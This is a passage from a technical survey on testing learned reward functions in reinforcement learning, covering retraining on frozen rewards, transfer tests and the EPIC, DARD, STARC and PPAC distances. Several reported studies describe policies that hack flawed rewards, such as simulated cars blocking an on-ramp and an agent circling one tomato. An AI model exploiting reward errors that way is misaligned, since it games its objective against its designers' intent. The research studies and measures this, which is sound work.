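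The 50 runs per budget are weaker evidence than 50 independent runs would be, because each group of five relearners shares one reward. A single bad reward can make all five runs fail, so the effective sample size is closer to ten. Poor reinforcement learning alone is unlikely to explain a difference between budgets, because the relearners all used the same algorithm and settings. McKinney and colleagues used a version of HalfCheetah that includes the robot's position in the observations, so the reward network could in principle compute the true reward, which is forward speed minus a penalty for force. The rewards failed even on this simple function, which is a bad sign for harder tasks, although failures there may have other causes.

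### Two rooms and a small grid

In a small gridworld, an experimenter can compute the relearner's policy directly instead of training it. The result is nearly the best policy for the learned reward, so if it performs badly, the learned reward is the cause. McKinney and colleagues did this in a 20-by-20 grid where a wall with a narrow gap separates two rooms, and the agent should stay in the inside one. They used 20 seeds and 2,500 comparisons per reward.

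With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and got a true return near zero. The samplers had mostly stayed inside, so the labels contained little information about the outside room. The network gave a few cells there a very high reward by accident. If one of those rewards was higher than any inside, the best policy for the learned reward was to leave the room.

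McKinney and colleagues then used an ensemble, which averages the outputs of five networks, each trained on a different resample of the labels. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler, while the samplers' returns hardly changed. Testing only the samplers would therefore have shown almost none of the ensemble's benefit.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why averaging helps. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells, the highest reward inside is 10, and a single network's outputs for the outside cells vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 5. The highest of 200 such values is about 14 on average, so the agent goes outside. If the five networks make independent errors, averaging divides the standard deviation by √5, to about 2.2. The highest value outside is then about 6, so the agent stays inside.

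Averaging doesn't remove errors that all five networks share. For example, five networks trained on the labels from Tien and colleagues' feeding task would probably all have given a high reward for moving the spoon behind the person's head.

McKinney and colleagues also tested longer sampler training in a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent starts in one corner and earns a reward of 10 for reaching another. Samplers and relearners both improved at first and then levelled off, with relearners doing slightly better. Unlike in HalfCheetah, more sampler training did not significantly lower the relearners' returns. However, a direct measure of the learned rewards' distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps.

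McKinney and colleagues suggest that a gradual decline is unlikely in a small grid. The sampler either finds the best policy for the learned reward in every round, so the relearner can only match it, or explores too little, and reward learning fails completely.

The two experiments also obtained their relearners in different ways, which may matter. In HalfCheetah, the relearner learns by trial and error, so it can fail because the reward guides early learning poorly. In the grid, the researchers calculated the policy, so it fails only if the wrong behaviour has the highest learned return. The grid experiment therefore could not have detected poor guidance. Training the grid relearners by trial and error would show whether this difference in method explains the different results.

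The HalfCheetah and two-room experiments both show that a sampler's score can be a poor guide to the reward's quality. Only the HalfCheetah experiment gives evidence that long sampler training is harmful, and the small grid is a counterexample, so this is not a general rule. McKinney and colleagues used a single reward network in HalfCheetah, so it is unclear whether an ensemble would help there.

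### Retraining before and after 2023

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues had already run a similar test in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), freezing learned rewards for Atari video games and training new policies on them. They found persistent reward hacking, where a policy exploits errors in the reward instead of doing the task, only when the preference feedback was frozen. They concluded that continued human feedback effectively prevents reward hacking in these games.

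This result is good news for someone who needs only the sampler. But the reward worked only as long as people kept correcting it, which is a problem for anyone who wants to reuse it. As McKinney and colleagues point out, the test took up half a page, and it did not examine what makes such failures more or less likely.

A more recent method passed a retraining test on several tasks. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward that a person has written. In their traffic task, self-driving cars should keep a motorway flowing, but the written reward is the vehicles' average speed. The cars learn to block the on-ramp so that nobody can merge and slow the others down. The method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the written reward and learns a correction g from comparisons:

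$$\hat r(s, a, s') = r_{written}(s, a, s') + g(s, a, s')$$

After each update, the researchers train a policy on the corrected reward, and a simulated teacher compares its behaviour with that of a fixed policy, for example one that imitates human drivers. When the written reward and the teacher disagree about which of two trajectories is better, PBRR tends to lower the reward of the one the teacher judges worse rather than raise the reward of the other. Otherwise, the reward for the fixed policy's behaviour could become too high, and training would produce policies that copy that behaviour instead of improving on it.

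Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then froze the repaired rewards and trained new policies with different random seeds. They report near-optimal results on three tasks: the motorway, lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. When they trained the policies for longer than they had during the repair, the true return stayed the same or improved on the motorway and pandemic tasks but eventually fell on the insulin task.

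They therefore recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies used during the repair. One of the main reasons to retrain is to use a better algorithm, but such an algorithm could find the remaining errors in fewer steps, so this advice may not apply.

PBRR may do well in this test because it has no long-lived sampler and instead retrains a policy from the same starting point with every update. If a reward misleads new policies, the teacher sees their behaviour in the next round. On these three tasks, however, the starting point during the repair was the fixed policy, which had already learned from human decisions or demonstrations. If the retrained policies also started there, the test was easier than the one McKinney and colleagues ran, where relearners started from random weights. The results are also averages over only three seeds.

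The same paper includes an example of a learned reward that misled a new policy. An agent had to water all the tomatoes in a small grid, and for every reward update, a new policy was trained from random weights. After 1,800 comparisons, a version of Christiano and colleagues' method had learned to reward every visit to a tomato cell. This fitted the labels, because trajectories that visited more tomatoes had always been preferred. The new policy therefore stayed on a single tomato, although the true reward counts only the first visit to each one. The policies' true returns fell and rose again as more labels arrived.

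Using the reward to steer an existing policy is a weaker test than training a new one from scratch. In *Extracting Reward Functions from Diffusion Models*, Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2023) work with models that plan a robot's movements by gradually removing noise from a random sequence. They learned a reward from the differences between a poor model and an expert one, then used it to steer a third model that was not involved in learning the reward. The third model's average score on three simulated robots rose from 71.4 to 78.8, so the reward was useful for another model. However, steering adjusts plans that the model could already make, so it is less likely to reach states where the reward is badly wrong.

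### When the best option is out of reach

Relearners trained in the original environment can't reveal every error in a learned reward. In the hallway, a reward that ranks the rooms A, C, B instead of A, B, C still leads the agent to A, but if the agent can't reach A, it goes to C instead of B. Gleave and colleagues give a similar example.

Each time the door to A is locked, the robot loses the 2 points it would have earned in B because of this mistake. If the door is locked one day in ten, the average loss is 0.2 points a day, which a user might accept. If C had a true reward of −100 because the robot falls down a staircase there, the robot would lose 102 points with each mistake, and the average loss would be 10.2 points a day, far more than it can earn by going to A. Error-free labels are the same in both cases, so the experimenter has to lock the door to find out whether the untested part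 of the order matters.

### When moves can go wrong

The best policy can also change when every option remains available. Gleave and colleagues give two reward functions, Path and Cliff, for a three-by-three grid. If every move succeeds, both have the same best policy, which walks along the middle row, so they would look equivalent in a test in this environment. If the floor is slippery, a move can take the agent in the wrong direction, and under Cliff the agent loses 4 points if it slips off the edge. Once the risk is large enough, the best policy for Cliff walks along the top row, losing 1 point to stay away from the edge. The best policy for Path doesn't take this detour.

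If the chance of falling on the middle row is q, the expected loss from falling is roughly 4q points, so the detour, which loses 1 point, is worthwhile when q is above 25%. If Cliff is the true reward but the learner has found Path, the error has no effect below this threshold and loses more points as q rises above it.

On a slippery floor, as with the lift in the hallway, the size of the reward differences matters as well as their order. Labels from an error-free teacher can give some information about these sizes if the clips combine different penalties, such as when the teacher compares one fall with three detours. But if nobody slips while the experimenter collects the clips, there may be no falls to compare. A zero-error reference policy can therefore fail on the slippery floor even though every label is correct.

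### Rewards for actions and rewards for outcomes

A learned reward can also depend on how actions work in the original environment. In the hallway, the left door always leads to room A, so a reward of 3 for choosing the left door fits the labels just as well as a reward of 3 for entering A. If a builder swaps rooms A and C, a robot that maximizes the reward for entering A still goes to the right room, but one that maximizes the reward for choosing the left door goes to C.

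In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2018) tested whether rewards learned from demonstrations worked for new agents and in new environments. According to Gleave and colleagues, this refined the usual test, in which a policy trained on the reward acts only in the original environment. Fu, Luo and Levine's method can make the reward depend only on the state, so that no action earns reward for its own sake. McKinney and colleagues describe the aim as separating the reward from the environment's transition dynamics.

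Restricting the reward to states solves only part of the problem. A state-based reward can still rank rooms B and C in the wrong order, and it can't express a preference about actions, such as a penalty for using too much force. New policies may also fail to learn from it. When Gleave and colleagues applied the method to a maze, the policy trained alongside the state-only reward did reasonably well, but new policies did badly even in the original maze. New policies have done better with other methods that learn from demonstrations. McKinney and colleagues cite 2020 work by Ni and colleagues in which new policies matched the expert.

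### A wrong rule that still works

A learned reward can also be wrong, and change completely in a new environment, without harming the policy. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, trained a reward network on images of a grid called CoinFlipGoal. At the start of each episode, a goal appears in the top left or bottom right corner, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching it. The network learned directly from the true reward of each move in an expert's episodes, so its training data contained no comparisons or wrong labels.

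The correct rule is to check where the goal was before the move and whether the agent now covers it. But when Michaud and colleagues measured how strongly the learned reward depended on each pixel, they found that it depended little on the image from before the move. They guessed that the network had learned a simpler rule, which gives 1 if no goal is visible and 0 otherwise. This rule works in CoinFlipGoal because the agent hides the goal by standing on it.

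Tests on handmade images suggest that the network had learned to subtract some reward for every visible goal. When the goal was removed from the grid, the network gave a reward close to 1, although the agent hadn't reached anything. With two goals, one of them under the agent, it gave about 0 instead of 1. With many goals, the reward was a large negative number.

The next test used the same learned reward in TwoGoals, a grid with goals in two corners. The learned reward was now about 0 on a goal and slightly negative elsewhere, while the true reward was 1 on a goal and 0 elsewhere. In both grids, policies trained on the learned reward still earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward. When the agent reaches one of the two goals, it covers that goal and leaves fewer visible, so reaching a goal still earns the most learned reward.

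Michaud and colleagues point out that the reward would fail if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals when the agent touched it. The best policy for the learned reward would go straight to that object and earn a true return of 0. They didn't run this experiment, but the result follows from the rule the network seems to have learned. Adding the object separates removing a goal from reaching it, which adding a second goal does not do, even though a second goal may look like the bigger change. A good transfer test therefore changes something the learned reward may rely on, which the experimenter can sometimes find by examining the reward first.

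### Which references to retrain

A policy's return can fall after the environment changes because the learned reward no longer works or because the task has become harder. To tell these two causes apart, the experimenter has to train a new true-reward policy in the changed environment. Michaud and colleagues did this with two Atari games. They fitted reward networks to images that included the score display, then hid the display and trained policies on the frozen rewards for 10 million steps. In the table, the ratio is the learned-reward policy's return divided by that of the true-reward policy in the same version of the game.

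| Game | Score display | True-reward policy | Learned-reward policy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Visible | 1,746 | 712 | 0.41 |
| Seaquest | Hidden | 934 | 540 | 0.58 |
| Breakout | Visible | 360.3 | 141.9 | 0.39 |
| Breakout | Hidden | 258.5 | 90.1 | 0.35 |

In Seaquest, the reward network relied mainly on the score display, and its output became much noisier without it. The learned-reward policy's return fell to 540, but the true-reward policy lost almost half its return too, so the ratio between them rose from 0.41 to 0.58. Dividing 540 by the old true-reward return of 1,746 would give 0.31 and make the ratio appear to drop.

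This doesn't mean the noisier reward was better. In Breakout, the network relied on the ball, and hiding the score left its output unchanged, yet the returns of both policies fell by more than a quarter. Either the policies used the score display or the returns vary a lot between runs. Drawing strong conclusions from any of these ratios would require several runs per condition.

Most of the other reference policies need the same treatment:

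| Policy | Reward in the changed environment | What the experimenter does |
|---|---|---|
| Policy under test | Learned reward, frozen | Trains a new policy |
| True-reward policy | True reward | Trains a new policy |
| Zero-error reference policy | Reward learned from error-free labels in the original environment, frozen | Trains a new policy |
| Trivial-reward control | Zero, a constant or random numbers | Trains a new policy |
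| Untrained policy | None | Runs it again |
| Original policy | None | Runs it again without further training |

The reward for the zero-error reference has to stay frozen. If the experimenter collected new error-free labels after the change, the comparison would measure how well the method learns in the new environment, not how well the old reward transfers.

The trivial-reward control is necessary because a change to the environment can make a policy's return depend little on the reward it was trained on. For example, if the doors to A and C are both locked, every policy that leaves the hallway enters B and gets a normalised return of 1.

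Researchers can also test the same frozen rewards and new policies in the original environment. If the relearner uses a different algorithm from the sampler, the true-reward policy has to use the relearner's algorithm too. Otherwise, a stronger algorithm could hide the fact that the reward has become less useful.

Running the original policy in the changed environment shows whether the change tests the reward. In their maze experiment, Gleave and colleagues moved a wall so that policies from the original maze ran straight into it, and only retrained policies could get a good return. If the original policy had still reached the goal, a new policy could have succeeded by learning the old route, and its score would have been weak evidence of whether the reward transfers.

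## Can a learned reward be compared with the true one without training a policy?

Every test so far trains at least one policy, which is slow and makes it hard to tell errors in the learned reward from failures of reinforcement learning. An experimenter who knows the true reward function can instead compare it directly with the learned one. A distance of zero between them should mean that the learner has recovered the reward exactly.

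A useful distance between reward functions has to depend only on differences that affect behaviour, so subtracting one function from the other doesn't work. In the hallway with three doors, rewards of 300, 200 and 0 are numerically far from the true 3, 2 and 0 but lead to the same behaviour. Rewards of 0.003, 0.002 and 0 are very close to −0.003, −0.002 and 0, yet room A is best under the first set and room C under the second.

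### Scaling and shaping

Multiplying a reward by a positive number λ multiplies every policy's return by λ, so the best policy stays the same. Potential shaping is a less obvious change. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and adds the discounted potential of the new state minus the potential of the old one to the reward of each move. Together, the two changes give

$$R'(s, a, s') = \lambda R(s, a, s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

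Suppose state X has a potential of 10, state Y has 20, and γ is 0.9. Shaping then adds 8 to the reward for a move from X to Y and −11 for a move back. Along a path, the potentials of the states in between cancel, so after T steps shaping adds a discounted total of γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The first term shrinks towards zero as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state. If a robot starts in X, shaping therefore lowers its total discounted reward by 10 in the long run under every policy, so it doesn't change which policies are better.

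Engineers use potential shaping to speed up learning, for instance by raising the potential near a goal so that each step towards it earns an immediate reward. Gleave and colleagues build on a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, who showed that any other kind of addition to the reward changes the best policies for some combination of reward and transition dynamics.

Adding the same constant to the reward at every step is a special case of shaping if episodes never end. With γ = 0.99, for example, a potential of −100 in every state adds 1 per step. In DERAIL's EarlyTerm tasks, a fall ends the episode, so adding a constant can change the best policy. A distance that ignores constants will miss such a change unless the experimenter also compares the zero-reward steps that would follow the fall.

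### How EPIC works

Gleave and colleagues' distance, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), first removes any shaping from both rewards. It replaces each reward by a standard version:

$$C(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, m(s') - m(s) - \gamma\, \bar m$$

Here m(s) is the average reward for leaving state s when the action and the next state are random and independent of each other, and m̄ is the average of m(s) over random states.

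To see that this works, take the potentials above and a true reward of zero everywhere. The shaped reward is −1 for staying in X, 8 for moving from X to Y, −11 for moving from Y to X and −2 for staying in Y. If both states are equally likely, leaving X earns 3.5 on average (counting moves back to the same state), leaving Y earns −6.5, and the overall average is −1.5. The standard version of the move from X to Y is

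$$8 + 0.9 \times (-6.5) - 3.5 - 0.9 \times (-1.5) = 0$$

which is the original reward. The other three moves also come out at zero.

The next step is to choose a coverage distribution, the set of transitions (with weights) on which to compare the rewards. The experimenter might record a policy that acts at random, for example. EPIC takes the correlation ρ between the two standardised rewards over these transitions and converts it into a distance:

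$$D = \frac{\sqrt{1 - \rho}}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change its correlation with another reward. Perfectly correlated rewards have a distance of 0, uncorrelated rewards about 0.71, and opposite rewards 1. Because of the square root, a small distance requires a very high correlation, and even a correlation of 0.98 gives a distance of 0.1. The rewards Path and Cliff, which have the same best policy until the floor becomes slippery, are 0.27 apart.

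A simpler method is to correlate the returns of whole episodes under the two rewards. Gleave and colleagues tried this in PointMass, where a robot moves along a line towards its centre, and got a distance of 0.56 between two rewards that differ only by shaping. The robot starts in a different place each time, so shaping adds a different amount to each episode's return. EPIC correctly gave a distance below 0.001 for the same two rewards.

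EPIC can also be fast. For 25 comparisons between five rewards in PointMass, a quick version took 17 seconds, compared with an estimated four hours for training three policies on each reward. The more precise version took almost two hours.

### A loose guarantee

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits the regret of the best policy for the learned reward. Write π* for an optimal policy for the true reward R and π̂ for one for the learned reward R̂. Then

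$$J_R(\pi^*) - J_R(\hat\pi) \le \frac{16 K \lVert R \rVert_2}{1 - \gamma} D(R, \hat R)$$

where ‖R‖₂ measures the typical size of the true reward. K describes the coverage. At no time step may either optimal policy make any transition with more than K times the probability that the coverage distribution gives it. If π̂ uses a transition that the coverage distribution leaves out altogether, no K is large enough and the theorem gives no limit.

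Even with good coverage, the limit on regret is loose. For a distance of 0.1, a discount of 0.99, K = 10 and a reward norm of 1, the formula gives a limit of 1,600. But if all rewards lie between −1 and 1, returns lie between −100 and 100, so regret can't exceed 200 anyway. The limit falls below 200 only if the distance is under 0.0125, which requires a correlation above 0.9996. Covering all transitions equally can also make K very large, up to 40,000 with 100 states and four actions.

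The theorem is still useful because it guarantees that regret approaches zero as the distance does, in every environment that meets the coverage condition. A policy's score in one maze gives no such guarantee about other mazes. But the theorem is of little use at the distances researchers measure, where only experiments can show whether the distance predicts a policy's return.

### Distances and returns in PointMaze

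In PointMaze, a ball has to get around a wall to reach a goal, and the wall is in a different place in the test maze. Gleave and colleagues learned rewards in the training maze with four methods, all using error-free data. One fitted a network to the true reward's values (regression), and one used preferences. The other two were versions of Fu, Luo and Levine's adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), one with a reward that depended on the state alone and one with a reward that depended on the state and action. They then trained nine new policies on each reward in each maze.

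The table gives EPIC distances from the true reward under three coverage distributions, recorded from a random policy, an expert, and a mixture that switched between the two with 5% probability at each step. Returns closer to zero are better. The researchers wrote the last reward, Mirage, by hand.

| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
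|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| AIRL, state only | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, state and action | 0.776 | 0.930 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, the distances clearly separate the good rewards from the bad ones, even in a maze that none of the methods had used. The policies trained alongside the AIRL rewards had scored −5.43 and −5.05 in the training maze, far better than new policies trained on those rewards. Policies trained on the state-only AIRL reward did very badly even though its distance of 0.404 corresponds to a correlation of 0.67.

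There are only four rewards, and they fall into two groups that are far apart, so almost any sensible measure might have separated them. Better evidence comes from rewards saved partway through learning, where distance and regret also tracked each other closely.

Among the good rewards, a smaller distance from the true reward did not mean a better policy. In the test maze, the preference reward led to a return of −5.04, which was better than the return from the regression reward, even though the regression reward was closer to the true one. It was also better than the return from the true reward. The difference between the preference and true rewards is probably not due to chance in the training runs, since the 95% intervals for their returns don't overlap (−5.22 to −4.88 for the preference reward and −7.14 to −5.82 for the true one).

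Two rewards at zero distance can also give different training results, because EPIC ignores shaping, which affects how fast a policy learns. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) reports a task where an agent has to reach a goal while avoiding bouncing balls. Policies trained on the true reward scored 9.61, while policies trained on a shaped version at zero distance from it scored 12.0. The two rewards have the same optimal policies, but the shaped one brought the algorithm closer to them within the training budget. In another task, with a robot arm, shaping made no clear difference. A distance from the true reward therefore can't replace the true-reward policy as a test of whether an algorithm can learn the task.

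### The Mirage reward

Gleave and colleagues designed the Mirage reward to defeat their own method. Mirage equals the true reward except near one spot on the far side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. A random policy rarely gets there and an expert almost never does, so recordings of either contain hardly any transitions on which the two rewards differ. With expert coverage, the estimated distance was 0.00005, the same as for the true reward compared with itself. Policies trained on Mirage did about as badly as those trained on the worst AIRL reward.

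This doesn't contradict the theorem. The best policy for Mirage goes to the false goal and stays there, so the coverage condition requires enough transitions at the false goal. If only one in 100,000 recorded transitions were there, K would have to be about 100,000. With a discount of 0.99 and a reward norm of 1, the theorem would then allow a regret of up to 8,000 even at a distance of 0.00005.

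The mixture revealed the problem, with a distance of 0.397, because the expert's moves often took the ball around the wall and the random moves took it away from the goal. Gleave and colleagues recommend this kind of broad coverage of plausible transitions. But to be sure the coverage condition holds, an experimenter would have to know which states the best policy for the learned reward visits, which usually requires training that policy.

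Gleave and colleagues point out that training a policy has the same limitation, since it reveals nothing about transitions that don't occur in the test. However, reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward states where the learned reward is too high, whereas a fixed set of recordings includes such states only by chance. Training a policy is therefore the stronger test for errors like Mirage's, provided that the policy explores enough to find them.

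Coverage can also make a good reward look bad. When the researchers confined the random policy to a tiny square that excluded the goal, the regression reward's distance rose from 0.036 to 0.705, about the same as the state-only AIRL reward's 0.713. In another test, they drew the states before and after each move independently, so most moves were physically impossible. The regression reward's distance was then 0.398, even though policies trained on it had done almost as well as those trained on the true reward.

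### Impossible moves

Wulfe and colleagues also object to EPIC because of impossible moves. Even if the coverage distribution contains only real transitions, EPIC's first step averages the reward over moves between randomly paired states, which for a household robot includes teleporting across the room. A learned reward was never trained on such moves, so its values for them are arbitrary and distort the standardised reward for real moves.

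Their alternative, the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), uses a model of the environment to draw the next states:

$$C_T(R)(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\, m_T(s') - m_T(s) - \gamma\, n(s, s')$$

The average m_T(s) includes only moves to states the robot can reach from s. The last term uses n(s, s′), the average reward for moves from a state the robot can reach from s to one it can reach from s′. Such a move may still be impossible, but both states are close to the real transition. Shaping cancels as before, and the remaining steps are the same as in EPIC.

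Wulfe and colleagues tested both distances on the bouncing-balls task and on a version of Reacher, with five runs each. The table shows distances for random coverage. The second row is the shaped true reward with random noise replacing its values for impossible moves. One of the two learned rewards was fitted to the shaped reward (regression) and the other to simulated preferences.

| Reward | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
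|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 0.642 | 0 | 12.2 | 0.529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression | 0.690 | 0.028 | 12.0 | 0.182 | 0.050 | 82.3 |
| Preferences | 0.697 | 0.110 | 10.8 | 0.165 | 0.064 | 32.8 |

On the balls task, the EPIC distance between the regression reward and the true reward was 0.690, about what an unrelated reward would get, although policies trained on the regression reward did well. When Wulfe and colleagues also trained the regression network on randomly paired states, the distance fell to 0.014, so the impossible moves clearly caused the high distance. The effect was probably larger than usual, since they deliberately gave the network input features that are sensitive to such moves. But the problem also appeared in Reacher, where they didn't choose features this way. There, EPIC placed the preference reward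 closer to the true reward than the regression reward, even though policies trained on the preference reward scored less than half as much as those trained on the regression reward.

DARD ranked these two rewards correctly, but its distances are hard to interpret because no single threshold for a "good" reward would have worked in both tasks. In Reacher, a distance of 0.050 went with a return of 82.3, and a distance of 0.064 with a return of 32.8. On the balls task, a distance of 0.110 went with a higher return than that of the true reward.

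DARD also does badly when all the moves available from a state earn nearly the same reward, since the differences between them may then be mostly noise. In PointMaze, where each step moves the ball only slightly, a regression reward's distance from the true reward was 0.195 under DARD and 0.015 under EPIC. With time steps five times as long, the distances fell to 0.016 under DARD and 0.006 under EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues couldn't reproduce the returns that Gleave and colleagues had reported for learned rewards in this maze. Their policies scored −8.02 with the regression reward and −4.73 with the true one, so the learned reward may have been worse than its EPIC distance suggests.

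The choice between EPIC and DARD depends partly on whether the dynamics will change. If they stay the same, a reward's values for impossible moves are irrelevant. If someone later adds a shortcut to the maze, some of those moves become possible, and DARD, computed with the old model, may have ignored errors that now matter. EPIC takes such moves into account, but a learned reward's values for them may be too arbitrary to be worth comparing.

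### STARC and the two-sided bound

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, use the environment's dynamics more fully. Their family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison, ignores shaping, scaling and any shift of reward between an action's possible outcomes that keeps its expected reward in the given environment the same. For example, the hallway's lift is equally likely to end in A or C, so changing its reward from 3 in A and 0 in C to 1.5 in both leaves every policy's expected return unchanged.

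To compute one such distance, the experimenter picks any fixed policy π, for example a random one, and estimates V(s), the expected return from each state under π. The standardised reward is

$$c(R)(s, a, s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\left[R(s, a, S') + \gamma V(S') - V(s)\right]$$

where S′ follows the environment's own dynamics. This measures how much more return the agent gets by taking action a first and then following π than by following π from the start. The experimenter then divides each standardised reward by its length as a vector, which removes the scale, and takes the ordinary distance between the two results. With this choice of length and distance, the result lies between 0 and 2.

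In the hallway without the lift, a random policy gets 5/3 on average under both the true and the learned reward. Subtracting that average turns the true rewards of 3, 2 and 0 into 1.33, 0.33 and −1.67, and the learned rewards of 3, 0 and 2 into 1.33, −1.67 and 0.33. After division by their common length of 2.16, the two are 1.31 apart, a large distance for a learned reward whose best policy has no regret.

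The distance is large because it reflects all policies, including suboptimal ones. For example, a policy that enters A two-thirds of the time and B otherwise has a learned return of 2 and a true return of 2.67. Switching to a policy that always enters C leaves the learned return at 2 but lowers the true return to 0. This drop is 89% of 3, the difference between the best and worst true returns in the hallway.

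Skalse and colleagues prove that the distance limits this kind of loss from both sides. Write W for the largest share of the true return's range that an agent can lose by switching to a policy that is at least as good under the learned reward. For a given environment, there are positive constants L and U such that, for all pairs of rewards,

$$L \cdot d(R, \hat R) \le W(R, \hat R) \le U \cdot d(R, \hat R)$$

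A small distance therefore guarantees a small worst-case loss, and a large distance means a bad switch exists. A distance of zero means the two rewards rank all policies identically. Any other distance with such a two-sided bound differs from STARC by at most constant factors. The theorem doesn't limit how far apart L and U are, so the range between them may be wide in practice.

EPIC provides neither side of this bound. Its upper limit grows with the size of the reward instead of the range of returns that policies can achieve. Suppose a robot gains 100 on sunny days and loses 100 on rainy ones, whatever it does. It also gains 1 for pressing the left of two buttons and loses 1 for pressing the right. The weather is random and changes daily. A learned reward has the weather right but the buttons reversed, so the best policy under the learned reward is the worst under the true one. With a discount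 factor of 0.99 and even odds for the weather and the buttons, EPIC gives a distance of 0.01, because the weather accounts for nearly all of the correlation. STARC gives 2, the maximum, because it removes the weather from the comparison.

Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC can assign a positive distance to two rewards that rank all policies the same way, so a positive distance does not imply regret. But Gleave and colleagues had already stated that no distance can put a lower bound on regret in arbitrary environments. In their example, the environment moves the agent to a random state regardless of its action, so all policies get the same return and regret is zero however different the rewards are.

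The two papers are consistent because Gleave and colleagues want a single distance that applies to every environment, while STARC computes a new one for each. Gleave and colleagues' example rules out a lower bound for a single distance. In the random environment, however, no action is better than another, so STARC standardises both rewards to zero and the distance between them is also zero. The bounds also concern different losses. STARC's lower bound guarantees that some harmful switch between policies exists, but not that the best policy for the learned reward is bad, as the hallway shows. A STARC distance computed for one maze may not hold for another. Skalse and colleagues recommend using the dynamics of the environment where the reward will be used. The experimenter only needs to be able to sample from those dynamics.

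They also criticise DARD because it has no proven regret bound and its standardised reward may rank policies differently from the original. In an environment with three states in a fixed cycle, they show that DARD gives a positive distance between two rewards that differ only on impossible moves. This example relies on a coverage distribution that includes impossible moves. Wulfe and colleagues used recorded transitions, for which DARD's formula gives zero for both rewards in this environment. The criticism applies to their version mainly because the last term of the formula can still include impossible moves in other environments.

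To test the distances, Skalse and colleagues generated 49,152 pairs of random rewards in random environments with 32 states and four actions. Each distance's correlation with the regret of optimal policies was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for the comparable version of STARC. This ranking may not hold for robots, because the test environments are small enough to solve exactly and random rewards may have different errors from learned ones.

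In larger environments, the experimenter has to estimate V, which can make the distances seriously wrong. For Reacher, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of about 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, instead of the correct 0. Their estimate for the negated reward was too low, at 1.71 instead of 2. Noise therefore seems more likely to pull all distances towards the value for unrelated rewards, about 1.41, than to always increase them, as Skalse and colleagues suggest. The estimates still ranked the four rewards in the expected order.

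### Scoring a reward when the true one is unknown

All of these distances require the true reward, which is usually known only in benchmarks. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods with each other, because a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be correct. However, methods that learn from the same data can make the same mistake.

Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, propose a score that needs only pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected. They assume that all preferred trajectories come from a single expert policy that is optimal for the unknown true reward, and that all rejected ones come from another, worse policy. The method builds a series of policies between the two and checks whether the learned reward ranks them in the right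 order:

1. From the preferred trajectories, an imitation algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the expert afterwards.
2. A first policy learns to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Each further policy shifts probability towards actions with a high Q:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a \mid s) \propto \pi_k(a \mid s) \exp\left(\frac{Q(s, a) - \mathbb{E}_{A \sim \pi_k}[Q(s, A)]}{\alpha}\right)$$

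4. The experimenter runs each policy, adds up the learned reward and ranks the policies by the result.

The constant α controls the size of each change. In theory, every policy in the series is better than the one before, so the correct order is known without the true reward. The score, called the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC), is the rank correlation between this order and the learned reward's ranking of the policies. It is 1 if the two orders match and −1 if they are reversed. The method trains policies, but never on the reward under test, so the same series can be used to evaluate any number of rewards.

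Wang and colleagues tested PPAC on five hand-made rewards in DoorKey, a grid where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, and in HalfCheetah. They compared it with STARC and with TAC, the alignment measure from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*. STARC is a distance, so lower values are better, while higher values are better for PPAC and TAC.

| Reward | DoorKey: STARC | DoorKey: TAC | DoorKey: PPAC | HalfCheetah: STARC | HalfCheetah: TAC | HalfCheetah: PPAC |
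|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 1 | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Shaped true reward | 1.32 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1.66 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1.73 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | 1.60 | −1 | −0.94 | 1.89 | −1 | −0.93 |

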